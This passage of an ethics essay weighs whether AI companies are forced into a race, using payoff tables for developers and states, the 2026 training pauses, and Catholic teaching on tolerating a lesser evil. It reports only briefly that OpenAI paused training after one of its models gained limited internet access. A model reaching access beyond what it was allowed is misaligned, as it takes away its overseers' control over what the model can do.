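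These labels can change. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, and a company could as easily move them back. Someone who joins as a safety researcher should ask what she would do if she were reassigned. Pay makes that question harder to answer well. Klueg warned that self-interest distorts judgements of proportion, and Grisez's produce buyer stopped noticing the mistreatment he had once disliked. An employee whose savings consist of the company's shares has reason to ask someone outside the company for their judgement.

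### Two developers

A developer who claims that others will build anyway is predicting the choices of people who are making the same prediction. To see what can go wrong, suppose two developers must each decide whether to build a powerful and risky AI system without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the developer whose choice is on the left.

| | The other refrains | The other builds |
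|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 1 |

A developer does better to refrain if the other developer refrains (4 to 3) and to build if the other builds (1 to 0). So building is the best choice only for a developer who expects the other to build. If both expect this, both build and get 1 each. Their predictions were correct, but each would have got 4 if both had refrained.

Neither developer has to be certain what the other will do. Let *q* be the probability that the other builds. Building is then worth 3 − 2*q* on average and refraining 4 − 4*q*, so building is better when *q* is more than a half. At 60 per cent, building is worth 1.8 and refraining 1.6, while at 40 per cent the values are 2.2 and 2.4. A modest change in what each expects, if both know about it, could therefore move them from both building, which is worth 1 to each, to both refraining, which is worth 4.

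Restraint becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose that there are eight, that one developer building is enough to defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint, and that each of the other seven is 90 per cent likely to refrain. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven refrain is about 48 per cent, and the eighth does better to build, even though nobody in the group is especially reckless or distrustful.

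If the developers care about the world and not just about themselves, the 3 and the 0 mean that each thinks things go fairly well if it builds alone and terribly if only the other does. They can't both be right. Suppose they are equally careful, and the true value of having one builder is 1.5, whichever it is. A public-spirited developer should then refrain even if the other builds, since one builder is better than two. The argument for building therefore depends on a developer's belief that it is much safer than its competitor, and most developers find that easy to believe. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a careful rival was an attempt to deal with this, but it applies only if OpenAI agrees that the rival is careful.

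### Is the race forced?

People who think nations must race usually assume different payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trusting the other to hold back doesn't remove the reason to race. The two sets of payoffs differ on whether building alone is better than nobody building, which depends on how likely the builder is to lose control of what it has built and how much it would gain by winning.

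The case for racing assumes that the winner gains a decisive advantage. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which said that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, that the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had announced. Amodei agrees in part, since he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

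Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including a war to stop a rival from winning, and that these would harm the winner too. They doubt that the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the others. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because a country's own racing affects what its opponent does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American companies that cite China as a reason to race may be helping to start a race they describe as unavoidable.

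Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out when a pause would be in a state's own interest. They give racing a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. A simplified version of their model, for two evenly matched states in a contest where the winner takes everything, shows how this works:

1. Count a safe win as 1. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5.
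2. A state that races alone wins, but with a 15 per cent risk. It can expect 0.85 minus 0.15 times the cost of a catastrophe.
3. This is better than 0.5 only if a catastrophe costs less than about 2.3 times what winning is worth.
4. If the rival is already racing, pausing gives up the chance of winning without removing the risk, so racing is still the better choice.

If a catastrophe would be less than 2.3 times as bad for a state as winning would be good, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above that threshold, they are in the same position as the two developers and could keep to a pause if they trusted each other. Human extinction would presumably be far above it. Roussel and colleagues still think the room for a moratorium is limited at present, because the outcome depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. They find signs that concern is rising, such as a poll in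 which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But public polls are only indirect evidence of what leaders believe, and one state might be more frightened than the other.

These papers are all about states, and companies are in a somewhat different position. They answer to investors, and a company that falls behind can go bankrupt in a way that the United States cannot. Some useful agreements between companies are also legally difficult without government support, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But a government can make every company in its territory slow down at once, and nobody can do that to states.

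### Pauses in 2026

More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months, but the companies did not pause. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because people could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Companies did stop for short periods in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules..." (Axios, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude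 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, says that the company wanted to better protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it might last longer.

These pauses disprove the claim that a leading company cannot stop at all, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop for long. Neither of OpenAI's pauses lasted more than two weeks. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, and the American companies are usually only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it. That is a sacrifice, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a delay meant losing its whole lead.

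Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law that would bind everybody. The difference is a fair measure of how much caution the company thinks it gives up because of competition.

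The announcements may matter more for their effect on expectations. On the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on AI companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far its intelligence may exceed that of humans. In the two-developer example, such statements make each developer think the other is less likely to build regardless. Companies can make these statements without following through, so checking matters too. Amodei has promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and wants governments to require the same of other companies.

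Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't want AI companies to control the pace of frontier development. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He also notes that Amodei called for slowing down while Anthropic was winning. That timing is a reason for suspicion, but the leading company can also wait most easily, and Anthropic's own policy calls for waiting when it is far enough ahead.

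### Doing evil and tolerating it

Someone who thinks building frontier AI is wrong may still see a careful builder as the lesser evil. Catholic teaching distinguishes between doing a lesser evil and tolerating one. In his letter to the Romans, the apostle Paul rejects doing evil so that good may come. Paul VI repeated this in *Humanae vitae*, his 1968 encyclical on birth control, and added that it is sometimes lawful to tolerate a lesser moral evil to avoid a greater one.

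To tolerate an evil is to leave it alone when one could oppose it. Aquinas, following Augustine, thought that a government might tolerate prostitution because suppressing it could lead to something worse, but he did not conclude that the government might run a brothel itself. A legislature might tolerate the training of risky models under supervision because a ban would lead developers to do the work in secret. A safety researcher might tolerate a launch that she had argued against. Anthropic can tolerate what OpenAI does, but the term doesn't apply to Anthropic's own training runs, because Anthropic decides whether to carry them out.

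If building frontier AI is wrong in itself, a developer can't justify it as the lesser evil, because refusing to build is not an evil. If a worse company then goes ahead, that company does the wrong. A consequentialist will object that this is the concern with clean hands that Glover criticized, and that the people who suffer from a disaster will not care who caused it. The objection is strongest when the rival is certain to go ahead and much more dangerous, but neither is clear from the evidence as of 2026.

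### The builders' best reply

A builder can accept this teaching but deny that it applies, because training an AI model is not wrong in itself, as rape, robbery and shooting prisoners are. People train models every day to translate documents and read X-rays, and training a larger model is the same kind of act with different risks. If so, the relevant rule is double effect, which may permit building. The developer does not intend a disaster, and the models do not need one to do good. The good must still be proportionate to the risk.

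Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also thinks the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and restrain the models, so a careful developer faces a smaller risk than a careless one and may lower everyone else's. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

This is a good reply, and it moves the dispute away from whether building is forbidden in itself. If it were, the critics would win outright. But the reply leaves the builders with three difficulties. One is that the risk falls on billions of people who have not agreed to it, which is why Benanti asks for public consent. Amodei accepts that society must have a say, but companies have kept building in the meantime.

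A proportionate reason must justify the pace of the work as well as the work itself. If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, the cures alone can hardly justify refusing to wait, unless the deaths in the meantime would outweigh that reduction. Amodei evidently thinks they would not, since he wants to slow down. Competitors keep Anthropic from slowing down further, so the argument again depends on correctly predicting what they will do.

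Finally, the company is judging its own case, with a great deal of money at stake. A developer that builds only because others will should be glad to promise to stop if they all do, so making that promise is one test of sincerity. Anthropic has not made it, though it has promised to match careful competitors. Perhaps this is because Amodei also thinks the technology is worth having. He may be right, but that reason would be just as strong if Anthropic had no rivals, so other developers' recklessness does not strengthen it.
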